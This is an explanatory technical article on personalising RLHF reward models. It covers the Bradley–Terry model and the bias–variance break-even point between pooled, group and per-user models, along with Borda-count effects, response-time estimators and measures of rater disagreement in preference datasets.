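# Personalised reward models for RLHF: when to fit one per user, one per group, or one for everyone

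## How a reward model is learned, and what changes when users disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers show people pairs of responses and ask which is better, fit a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Most reward models pool everybody's choices into one notion of a good response, according to *PerSPL* (2026), which proposes a different way to train them. A personalised reward model can give the same response a high score for one user and a low score for another.

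Whether to personalise a reward model depends largely on how much data each user supplies. People disagree about what makes a good answer, so one model for everyone will be wrong for many of them. But each person supplies only a few choices between answers, and a model fitted to so few is unreliable.

### From a choice to a score

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a designer writes the rule that sets the reward. For a task like "give a helpful answer", nobody knows how to write that rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern alternative to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring the objective from people's preferences between behaviours. The standard method for language models came with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and is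 explained plainly in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). The method starts with a language model that can already follow instructions.

1. The language model writes two responses to the same prompt.
2. A person reads both and picks the better one. One such judgement is a comparison.
3. The developer fits a reward model to a large set of comparisons. Its input is a prompt and a response, and its output is a single number.
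4. The developer trains the language model by reinforcement learning to raise that number, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A simpler option is to leave the language model as it is, have it write several responses and show the user the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling.

Kaufmann and colleagues list practical advantages of keeping the third step separate from the fourth. Developers can fit the reward model with ordinary supervised learning, test it in isolation, and use it on responses that no person has read. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model but keep the same assumption about how people choose.

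RLHF is now only one part of the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In Lambert's account, it handles style and preferences that are hard to quantify, while other stages train the model to follow instructions and reward it for answers that a program can check. He gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The model could bluntly advise them to practise their slides and get some sleep, or it could be warmer and sympathise first. Neither reply is a mistake, and two people could easily prefer different ones.

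The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is then

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts a 50% chance that a user will prefer either one. If one response leads by one point, the predicted chance that the user will prefer it is 73%, and a two-point lead makes it 88%. Adding five to every reward would change no prediction, because a reward has meaning only relative to other rewards.

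Fitting means looking for the rewards under which the recorded choices were most probable. If $y_i^{+}$ is the response that the person chose in comparison $i$ and $y_i^{-}$ the one they rejected, the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood

$$\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{+}) - r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big).$$

Suppose the warm reply wins seven of ten comparisons with the blunt one. If its reward is higher by $\Delta$, the log-likelihood is $7\log\sigma(\Delta) + 3\log\sigma(-\Delta)$. A reward gap of zero gives −6.93. A gap of two gives −7.27, which is worse because it assigns too low a probability to the blunt reply's three wins. The best value is −6.11, at $\Delta = \log(7/3) \approx 0.85$, where the predicted probability that the warm reply wins equals the observed 70%.

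In practice, a reward model has to score text that nobody has compared, so it cannot keep a separate number for each response. Developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the simplest case. The language model turns a prompt and response into an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Finding the weights is then logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings. For the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, $d$ is 4,096, which is a lot of weights to estimate from one person's choices.

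### What the pooled model leaves out

The log-likelihood does not depend on who made each choice. The fitted gap is 0.85 whether the seven-to-three split comes from one person asked ten times, who leans towards the warm reply but wavers, or from ten people with firm tastes, seven of whom would always choose the warm reply and three of whom never would.

Label noise occurs when a person wavers and might answer the same comparison differently if asked again. Preference heterogeneity means real differences between users' rewards, as when users have firm but opposite tastes. When one pooled reward model is fitted to all users' comparisons without regard to who made them, heterogeneity looks just like noise.

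Some researchers let raters differ, but only in reliability. In the version Liu and colleagues describe, each rater has a number $\beta$ that multiplies the reward difference, so a careful rater's choices follow the rewards closely and a careless rater's are nearer to random. This is a sensible correction for noise, but it does not help with the panicking presenter, because everyone still has the same favourite for any positive $\beta$.

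Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, illustrate the problem with pooling preferences using a subjective question for which 51% of people prefer the first of two responses and 49% prefer the second. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the first response, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or mix the two in proportion to their support, which leaves everybody unhappy about half the time. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the fitted rewards for the two responses differ by only 0.04. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the same effect with two users, one who likes formal answers and one who likes casual ones. Their opposite choices average out to nearly equal rewards, and neither user gets what they want.

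Barreto and colleagues turn the example into a general inequality by treating it as a game. A player picks one of two responses, a user arrives at random, and the player scores a point if the user prefers that response. Let $p_u$ be the probability that user $u$ prefers the first response. A player who has to pick before the user arrives can do no better than side with the majority, for an expected score of $\max(\mathbb{E}[p_u],\,1-\mathbb{E}[p_u])$. One who picks after seeing which user has arrived can side with that user, and

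$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(p_u,\,1-p_u)\big] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[p_u],\,1-\mathbb{E}[p_u]\big).$$

Choosing the best response for each user works at least as well, on average, as choosing the best single response for everyone. If 51% of users always prefer one response and 49% always prefer the other, choosing per user gives everyone the response they prefer, while a single choice does so for only 51%. But if some users prefer the first response 60% of the time and others 90%, the two approaches do equally well, because the first response is the right pick for all of them. Differences between users make a single choice worse only when they change which response a user would rather have.

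A pooled reward model also loses information about how strongly people care. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the rater's identity as "hidden context", information that affects the choice but that the reward model doesn't receive. They prove that a pooled fit then ranks responses by Borda count, which scores each option by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function free to take any shape. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants, most of them from high-income families, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of value from reading about the grant and 20% gain ten. Mentioning it would then add an average of 1.2 units per user, but four in five users prefer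 responses that leave it out, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less.

### Bias, variance and users the model has not met

In the inequality, every $p_u$ is known, but in practice a developer has to estimate it from the user's own comparisons. This causes problems for per-user models, which are reward models each fitted to one user's comparisons alone.

In the earlier example of warm and blunt replies, suppose half of all users choose the warm reply 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. Giving everyone the same reply satisfies users 50% of the time, while knowing each user's leaning would raise that to 80%. If the developer has only one comparison from each user and follows it, the comparison points the wrong way one time in five, and the satisfaction rate is 68%. With three comparisons and a majority vote, it is about 74%, so even very little personal data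 beats pooling here. But if all users chose the warm reply 80% of the time, the pooled choice would satisfy them 80% of the time, and personalising from one comparison each would lower that to 68%.

Heterogeneity bias is the error for a user that comes from training the model on people with different preferences, and more data from those people does not remove it. Variance is the error that comes from fitting on a limited sample of comparisons, and it shrinks as the sample grows. A model fitted to pooled data has low variance but keeps the bias, while a per-user model has no heterogeneity bias but high variance. Barreto and colleagues likewise conclude, in a more general setting, that when users agree, a model that can distinguish between them gains nothing from doing so and may need more training examples to reach the same error.

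It also matters whether the model has to predict the preferences of seen users, whose comparisons helped train its shared part, or unseen users, who arrive afterwards. A method may predict a seen user's choices on new prompts quite well but be unable to predict an unseen user's, so Barreto and colleagues call the first ability intra-user generalisation and the second inter-user generalisation. Unseen users matter most for a product with a steady flow of new customers. A pooled model can score responses for them as it does for anyone else, but a collection of per-user models can't until they have made some comparisons of their own.

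Unlike a pooled fit, personalisation needs a dataset that records which rater made each comparison, though an anonymous ID number for each rater is enough.

### The range of choices

Several designs fall between one model for everyone and one model per user. The counts below assume $N = 1{,}000$ users and a reward that is a weighted sum of $d = 4{,}096$ embedding numbers.

- One pooled model. Every user gets the same reward function, with 4,096 weights to fit.
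- $K$ group models. Each user belongs to a group, and each group has its own reward model. Five groups need 20,480 weights, plus a decision about where each user belongs.
- Shared features with user weights. All users together determine $k$ reward dimensions $\phi(x,y)$, which might come to resemble warmth or brevity, and user $u$ has a short vector $w_u$ that says how much they care about each: $r_u(x,y) = w_u^{\top}\phi(x,y)$. With eight features there are 32,768 shared weights and only eight more per user.
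- Partial pooling. The estimate for each user draws on their own data and on the population's, with more weight on their own as it grows. One way to set this up is to split the user's weights into a population part and a personal departure, $w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$, as *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) does. A penalty on large departures then keeps users with few comparisons close to everybody else.
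- $N$ separate models. Each user has all 4,096 weights to themselves, about 4.1 million in total, and no comparison helps to fit more than one user's model.

These designs overlap. Group models with $K=1$ are the pooled model, and with $K=N$ they are separate models. Barreto and colleagues warn that a shared-feature model with too many features can also become, in effect, an independent model for each rater. Partial pooling combines easily with shared features, as the formula above shows. A developer can decide separately, and later, whether to aggregate several reward models into a single policy that serves everyone.

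In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) framed the problem in RLHF as a tradeoff between bias from heterogeneous preferences and variance from fitting each model on less data. They proved guarantees for a shared-feature method and a clustering method.

Statisticians had been modelling differences between judges for much longer. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes a version of the Bradley–Terry model that Böckenholt published in 2001, in which item $i$ has the score $\lambda_i + U_{i,s}$ when subject $s$ is judging. Here $\lambda_i$ is the item's average score and $U_{i,s}$ is that subject's departure from it. The standard deviation of the departures measures how much the judges differ. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review, covers similar random effects, which account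 for the dependence between choices made by the same person. That work mostly concerned a fixed set of items, such as a list of universities, that the same judges compared repeatedly. A reward model has to score responses that did not exist when the raters made their choices, so a user's departure has to depend on features of the text instead of on particular items, and the developer has to find those features as well.

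## What pooling costs and what separate models cost

The trade-off between bias and variance is easiest to calculate when the reward has a single feature, such as warmth, and users differ only in how much they care about it. Let $t_i$ be user $i$'s weight on warmth. If one response is a unit warmer than the other, their rewards differ by $t_i$, and the user picks the warmer one with probability $\sigma(t_i)$. The weights have variance $T$ across users. Suppose each of $N$ users makes $n$ comparisons, and each comparison gives an unbiased estimate of that user's weight with variance $v$. A single choice doesn't give such an estimate, but a fit to many choices behaves roughly as if each one did.

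### The break-even point

A per-user model averages the user's own $n$ estimates. This average has no heterogeneity bias, so its expected squared error is its variance, $v/n$.

The pooled model averages all $nN$ estimates and gives everyone the result. Noise in this average adds $v/(nN)$ to the squared error. The difference between the average user's weight and user $i$'s own adds $T(1-1/N)$, which is slightly less than $T$ because user $i$ is part of the average. For a typical user, then,

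$$E_{\text{pooled}} = T\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big) + \frac{v}{nN}, \qquad E_{\text{separate}} = \frac{v}{n}.$$

Subtracting $v/(nN)$ from both errors leaves $T(1-1/N)$ against $(v/n)(1-1/N)$. They are equal when

$$n = \frac{v}{T}.$$

Recruiting more users makes the pooled estimate more precise, but it doesn't change how many comparisons a user must make before a separate model is better for them. At the break-even point, the noise in a user's own estimate is as large as the differences between users.

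Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison between responses that differ by $z$ units of the feature provides information $z^2p(1-p)$ about the weight, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first response, so the variance $v$ is roughly $1/[z^2p(1-p)]$. For a one-unit difference, $v$ is 4 when the choice is near 50/50, 6.25 when the user picks one side 80% of the time, and 21 at 95%. The variance rises because a near-certain choice provides little information about how strong the preference is.

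If $T = 0.25$, the standard deviation is 0.5. When the average user is indifferent to warmth, a user one standard deviation above the average picks the warmer response 62% of the time, and a user one below picks it 38% of the time. This disagreement is fairly mild, and the break-even point is $4/0.25 = 16$ comparisons per user.

| Comparisons per user | Separate models | Pooled, 10 users | Pooled, 1,000 users |
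|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.305 | 0.251 |
| 16 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.229 | 0.250 |

With five comparisons per user, separate models have about three times the error of a model pooled over 1,000 users. With 100 per user, the pooled model has about six times the error of the separate ones. The extra 95,000 comparisons lower the pooled model's error by less than 0.001, because almost all of that error is heterogeneity bias. If users disagreed more, with $T = 1$, separate models would match the pooled model's error after four comparisons per user.

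The formula describes a typical user, but individual users can be far from typical. In a large population, someone whose weight is two standard deviations from the average has a squared bias of 1 under the pooled model, so their own model is better after four comparisons, while someone a quarter of a unit from the average needs 64 comparisons. The pooled average also shifts towards the users who supply the most data. The lower bound for pooled regression in *Multitask Learning and Bandits via Robust Statistics* (2021) weights each user's difference from the others by how many observations they contributed, so a few prolific raters can raise the bias for everybody else.

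The same threshold appears in much more general settings. In *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) studied models trained on data that stays on many separate devices. They proved that pooling is minimax optimal when the squared differences between users are below the order of $1/n$, meaning that no method can improve on its worst-case guarantee by more than a constant factor. Above that threshold, fitting each user separately is minimax optimal. The proof requires users to have similar amounts of data and a loss function that is smooth and strongly convex, so that it has a single minimum. Logistic regression on fixed embeddings can meet the condition on the loss, but fine-tuning a whole language model generally doesn't. *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax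 Guarantees* (2024) analyses a method with an adjustable amount of sharing and finds the same two rates at the extremes.

These results ignore constant factors, which in practice decide whether the break-even point is 16 comparisons or several thousand. Chen and colleagues suggest simply fitting both kinds of model and keeping the one with the lower error on test data. They add that more sophisticated methods could do better than either. Agorio, Cerviño and colleagues (2025) prove in *Cross-Learning from Scarce Data via Multi-Task Constrained Optimization* that, for estimating averages of Gaussian data, keeping each user's estimate within a suitable distance of a common one beats both full pooling and separate estimates, so switching abruptly from one to the other at the break-even point is a poor choice.

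### Where the approximation breaks

The calculation is least reliable for users with very few comparisons. If a user picks the warmer response all five times, the log-likelihood of a weight $t$ is $5\log\sigma(t)$, which keeps rising as $t$ grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. The chance of five identical choices is 6% for a user with no preference and 33% for a user who favours one side 80% of the time. The true expected squared error at $n = 5$ is therefore infinite, not the 0.8 in the table.

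Developers avoid this by adding a penalty on large rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues do the same in their theory, because the loss may otherwise have no minimum. The penalty keeps a per-user estimate finite by pulling it towards indifference, which introduces its own bias. With a penalty, a separate model can do much better at $n = 5$ than the table suggests, although it is no longer based strictly on that user's data alone.

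Squared error is also an imperfect guide to which response a user should get. In the earlier example, half of all users leaned 80% towards the warm reply and half leaned as strongly towards the blunt one, so the reward gaps are about +1.39 and −1.39. With $T$ at 1.9 and $v$ at 6.25, the formula gives a break-even point of a little over three comparisons, yet following a single comparison already beat giving everybody the same reply. Choosing between two responses requires only the sign of the gap, not a good estimate of its size.

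A more accurate per-user model would hardly ever change which response someone received when nearly all users prefer the same one. If the reward gap between two responses averages 2 across users, with a standard deviation of 0.5, only a user more than four standard deviations below the average would prefer the other response.

### The effect of dimension

Reward models for language have many features, and a user's comparisons have to determine the weight on each. Suppose there are $d$ features and the two responses in every comparison differ by one unit on each feature, in a random direction. Each weight then has an error variance of about $v/n$, so the squared errors over all $d$ weights add up to about $dv/n$. The calculation by Agorio and colleagues has the same factor of $d$.

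To make the comparison fair, hold the total heterogeneity at $T = 0.25$ by giving each weight a variance of $0.25/d$ across users. The reward gap on a given pair of responses then still varies across users with variance 0.25, so people disagree about a typical pair just as much as before. The total squared error in the weights also equals the expected squared error in the reward gap for a new pair. The break-even point becomes

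$$n = \frac{dv}{T}.$$

| Features | Break-even comparisons per user | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 minutes |
| 8 | 128 | about 1 hour |
| 64 | 1,024 | about 8.5 hours |
| 4,096 | 65,536 | about 546 hours |

A user might make 16 comparisons and a paid rater 128, but almost nobody will make 65,536, which would take nearly 14 weeks at 40 hours a week. An unrestricted per-user model on a 4,096-dimensional embedding therefore fails for lack of data, even if users do disagree.

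The formula is optimistic when $n$ is smaller than $d$. The differences between the embeddings are then usually linearly independent. When they are, some set of weights reproduces every choice the user made, however random those choices were, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is always infinite. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) rules out this problem for its common reward model by assuming that the comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space. If they don't, some weights are impossible to estimate.

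A pooled model also needs more comparisons when the dimension is high, but it can draw them from all its users. With 1,000 users and 100 comparisons each, the variance of a pooled fit with 4,096 weights is about $4096 \times 4/100{,}000 = 0.16$, in addition to a heterogeneity bias of 0.25. With only five comparisons each, the variance would be about 3.3, far more than the bias. Adding users reduces this variance, whereas a separate model improves only when its own user makes more comparisons.

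The calculation assumes that people's differences are spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. The argument for shared features is that if the differences lie mostly along a few directions, and a developer can learn those directions from everyone's comparisons, each user needs only enough data to estimate their position along them.

### What a pooled fit converges to

So far the pooled model has been aiming at the average user's weight and missing each person by their distance from that average. With Bradley–Terry data, it doesn't quite aim at the average. Suppose a large population compares the same two responses, and $\Delta_u$ is user $u$'s reward gap. The pooled fit chooses the gap $\hat\Delta$ that reproduces the overall share of choices, so with unlimited data

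$$\sigma(\hat\Delta) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta_u)\big].$$

A pooled reward model matches users' average choice probability, which generally differs from the choice probability at their average reward. The logistic function flattens out at both ends, so raising one user's reward gap between two responses from 5 to 10 changes the average gap a lot but hardly changes how often that user picks the first response.

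This can reverse a ranking. Let 40% of users have a gap of +5 and 60% a gap of −2. The average gap is $0.4 \times 5 - 0.6 \times 2 = +0.8$, in favour of the first response. Users with a gap of +5 choose that response 99.3% of the time and users with a gap of −2 choose it 11.9% of the time, so it wins

$$0.4 \times 0.993 + 0.6 \times 0.119 = 46.9\%$$

of all choices. The pooled gap converges to −0.12, and the reward model scores the second response higher. If everyone had the average gap of +0.8, the first response would have won 69% of the time.

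More data of the same kind will not correct the ranking. A population in which every user has a gap of −0.12 would produce the same 46.9%. If each person answers once and anonymously, the two populations can't be distinguished from their choices, even though the average reward favours a different response in each.

The discrepancy is small when the gaps are small, because the logistic function is nearly straight around zero. If all the gaps in this example are divided by ten, the average is +0.08 and the pooled fit converges to about +0.076. In the break-even calculation, where the standard deviation is 0.5, normally distributed gaps with an average of 1 give a pooled fit of about 0.95. The formula for the pooled error is a good approximation when disagreement is mild, but it understates the error when some users have very strong preferences.

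Whether the average reward is the right target is a separate question. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of +5 means that a user makes the same choice almost every time. But someone may be perfectly consistent about a trivial preference, so treating that user as having more at stake than one with a gap of −2 requires assuming that consistency reflects how much people care and that rewards are comparable between people.

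A model fitted to one user's comparisons avoids the averaging problem altogether, as long as that user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### Rankings by Borda count

With three or more responses, the pooled model may be unable to reproduce users' choices. Suppose three-quarters of users prefer A to B by two points and B to C by another two, while the rest have the opposite preferences. A then beats B in 69% of comparisons, and B beats C in 69%. A Bradley–Terry model adds the two fitted gaps and predicts that A will beat C 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves more generally that one Bradley–Terry model can't represent a mixture of users who each follow their own.

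The pooled fit has to compromise, and for uniformly drawn pairs the result is the ranking by Borda count, or overall win rate, that Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. The reason lies in the condition for a maximum of the log-likelihood. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of choices that response $a$ wins against $b$. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$'s reward to zero gives

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b).$$

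The model's predicted number of wins for each response must match the observed number. The predicted number increases with $\hat r(a)$, so a response that wins more often overall gets a higher reward. Adding a penalty on large rewards doesn't change this order.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that when users choose without noise, this ranking ignores how strong their preferences are. A response's Borda count is then its average percentile in users' personal rankings, so a user who finds their top response life-changing counts no more than one who finds it marginally better than the rest. That hurts the low-income applicants in the Pell Grant example, but it can also be a protection, as they point out, because a system that maximises average reward may cater to a small group with extreme preferences.

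Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking does agree with average reward if users' departures from the average are independent from one response to the next and follow the same distribution for each, with a mild condition on the distribution's shape. Roughly, people must disagree to the same extent about every response. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition, since most of the disagreement concerns whether to mention the grant. They also prove that the pooled model can put some responses in the wrong order even when most users prefer the response with the higher average reward in every pair.

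A pooled model can favour responses that few people really want. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium-length ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But a medium summary beats either alternative in 50.3% of choices, so it comes first in the Borda count.

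The ranking also depends on which responses the developer happened to put in front of raters. Another of their examples has two equally common types of user:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The first two responses appear equally often in the data. If the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, the second ranks above the first, which matches their order by average reward. If it makes up 4%, the first ranks above the second, even though nobody's preferences have changed. This reversal would persist with infinite data.

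Shirali and colleagues found similar behaviour in a Pew Research Center survey question that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning, and treated the four possible answers as the options to rank. Borda count put the third answer first, although it was the second or third choice of each group, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between answers changed the Borda winner. They picked this question to illustrate the effect, so it isn't evidence of how often the effect occurs.

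Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the harm from pooling on real comparisons of chatbot responses. For half of the data, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half the less harmful one. The reward model received no label showing which instruction applied, so the two halves behaved like two groups of users with different tastes. They measured harmlessness by how often the model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot.

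| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model was worse at each task than the model trained for that task. These groups were unusually distinct and each had plenty of data, which is when separate models should do best.

### Recovering the average from anonymous data

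When raters are anonymous, no way of fitting their choices reliably recovers average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that uses only anonymous comparisons, even an unlimited number of them, gets the ranking wrong for some population. Gölz and colleagues (2025) show that, in the worst population, the best achievable average utility is at least roughly $\beta/2$ times what a method based on choices attains, where $\beta$ measures how sharply choices follow utility. At $\beta = 10$, the best alternative can have about five times the average utility of the one selected.

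Shirali and colleagues show that an approximate correction is possible if each comparison comes with a second one by the same user. They conclude that a method can be fully accurate and use the data efficiently only if it fits a separate reward model for each user, which requires more training and storage.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the time each person takes to answer. It assumes a drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision-making in psychology, in which evidence accumulates as a random walk that drifts towards the preferred response at a speed equal to the reward gap $\Delta$. The person chooses when the walk reaches a boundary at $+b$ or $-b$. The probability of choosing the first response, regardless of the time taken, is $\sigma(2b\Delta)$, as in the Bradley–Terry model. But stronger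 preferences also produce faster decisions, so response time provides information about preference strength that the choice alone does not.

In the reversal example, setting $b = 0.5$ reproduces the same choice probabilities. Under the model, users who prefer the first response (a gap of +5) then take about half as long to choose, on average, as users who prefer the second (a gap of −2). The first response is still chosen less often overall.

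The estimator multiplies each choice, coded as +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on the response time, and averages the results. The weight is close to $b$ divided by the response time for very fast answers and falls towards zero for slow ones. Echenique and colleagues prove that if $b$ is known, this average is an unbiased estimate of the mean reward gap, whatever the mix of preferences. They also estimate $b$ from the frequency of very fast answers, and prove that the average computed with this estimate converges to the true mean even if every rater makes only one choice. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the developer can recover the population's average feature weights by using the weighted choices as outcomes in an ordinary least-squares regression.

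In simulations with four features and a variance of 0.25 for each weight, the error of the pooled Bradley–Terry fit levelled off above zero as the sample grew, even though the researchers gave the fit the true value of $b$. The error of the response-time estimator kept shrinking.

Their test on real data used 13,793 choices that 98 participants made between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The target was the average of the participants' individual Bradley–Terry fits. With samples of up to 5,000 anonymous choices, the pooled fit levelled off at a cosine similarity of 0.993 to 0.994 with the target, and the response-time method reached about 0.998. Those are angular errors of about 6.5 and 3.6 degrees. The improvement is consistent with the theory, but the pooled fit was already close. The researchers had also dropped two participants who always chose the same way. Their individual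 fits would have been infinite, and strength of preference is hardest to infer from choices like theirs.

Applying this to language models would need new data, since the standard preference datasets don't record response times. The method also requires everyone to have the same boundary $b$, but some raters are more cautious than others, and when boundaries differ the basic estimate of $b$ converges to the lowest one in the population. Reading time is another difficulty, because reading two long responses can take much longer than choosing between them. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a fixed delay before the decision begins, but they leave random delays to future work.

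Even if all of this worked, the method would recover only the average preference. That would give a pooled model a better target, but the heterogeneity bias $T$ would remain for each user.

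## Collecting the data: measuring disagreement and dividing comparisons among raters

The break-even point $dv/T$ depends on how much users disagree ($T$) and how noisy each comparison is ($v$), and a developer has to estimate both from data. Many preference datasets don't allow these estimates. Anthropic's HH dataset of helpful and harmless responses has 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) points out that it doesn't show which annotator made each choice and has only one annotator per prompt.

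The data must include at least an anonymous ID for each rater, and each rater has to make several comparisons before a model can find any pattern in their choices. Some comparisons also have to be shown to many raters, or to the same rater twice.

### Telling disagreement from noise

Suppose the warm reply beats the blunt one in 70% of choices. To find out whether people waver or have firm but different tastes, the developer can ask some of them again. Let $p_u$ be the probability that user $u$ picks the first response, and $\bar p$ the average of $p_u$ over users. The probability that two randomly chosen users make the same choice is

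$$A_{\text{different}} = 1 - 2\bar p(1-\bar p),$$

and the probability that one user makes the same choice twice is

$$A_{\text{same}} = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[p_u(1-p_u)\big].$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives

$$A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{different}} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_u).$$

If people agree with themselves more often than they agree with others, the difference is therefore due to preference heterogeneity. In the example, two different users agree 58% of the time. If everyone wavers in the same way, each user also agrees with themselves 58% of the time, whereas users with firm tastes agree with themselves 100% of the time.

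Mild heterogeneity is harder to detect. If there is one feature, the responses differ on it by one unit, the average user is indifferent and $T = 0.25$, users agree with each other 50% of the time and with themselves about 53% of the time. A developer would need more than a thousand repeated comparisons, across all raters, to distinguish a gap that small from chance. The formula also assumes the second answer is independent of the first. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make noise look like heterogeneity, so raters should repeat a comparison only after a long gap.

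A rater's choices on different prompts can be evidence of the same preference if the developer knows which features the chosen replies share. If someone chooses the warmer reply to questions about a presentation, a job interview and a broken boiler, a preference for warmth is a likely explanation. Twenty comparisons by one rater contain 190 pairs of choices to check for such patterns. But if the model has no feature for warmth, a consistent preference for it will look like noise.

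### Describing the disagreement in a dataset

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, propose measures for deciding whether a dataset has anything to personalise. To measure disagreement between users, they count the comparisons on which any user differs from the rest, and those on which at least 30% of users differ from the majority. They measure each user's consistency by how stable that person's choices are over time and in similar situations. To find minority views, they class users as minority users if their choices match the majority vote less than 50% of the time.

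They applied the measures to three datasets. Reddit TL;DR contains human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts. The other two are synthetic. P-SOUPS has personas with opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, and Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as simulated users.

| Dataset | Samples | Users | Any disagreement | At least 30% differ | Match with majority vote |
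|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 53,000 | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | 179,000 | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 333,000 | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

Personal-LLM has a clear minority user, who agrees with the majority only a third of the time. The personas in P-SOUPS disagree about nearly everything, but none is a minority user by this definition, because their opposite preferences leave no stable majority to differ from.

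The synthetic users are built to be perfectly consistent. We don't know how consistent the TL;DR raters are, because the data has no repeated annotations. Dong and colleagues expect people to be less consistent when they have no strong views or when the two responses are nearly the same.

The other measures are hard to interpret without the consistency figure. The share of comparisons with any disagreement rises with noise and the number of raters. If raters have identical tastes but each picks the wrong response 10% of the time, a group of five will disagree on 41% of comparisons and a group of ten on 65%.

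Five raters with identical tastes who judge every pair could produce all of the TL;DR figures through noise alone. Suppose they have no preference on 42% of the pairs and choose at random, and on the rest they mistakenly choose the option they like less 3.6% of the time. They would disagree on 49% of pairs, at least two of the five would differ from the majority on 27%, and each rater would match the majority, which includes their own vote, 85% of the time. The real annotators may well differ in their preferences, but these measures can't establish that they do.

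Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled model's performance and individual users' consistency. However, the rate at which people repeat their choices can be slightly lower than the highest accuracy a model can reach. Someone who picks their favourite 95% of the time repeats a choice about 90% of the time, but a model that always predicts the favourite is right 95% of the time. If the repeat rate is 90%, the highest possible accuracy is between 90% and about 95%, depending on how the inconsistency is spread over the comparisons.

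### Three datasets of human choices

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models. Most held six conversations on topics they chose: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which offered two responses at each turn.

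PRISM has 27,172 of these rated sets of responses. Zhang and colleagues count each set as one comparison, for a median of 19 per participant. Pairing all the responses within each set would produce up to 45 pairs per participant on average, but many pairs would share ratings, so they would provide less information than 45 separate comparisons. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that a slider takes more thought than a simple choice and adds noise to each person's answers.

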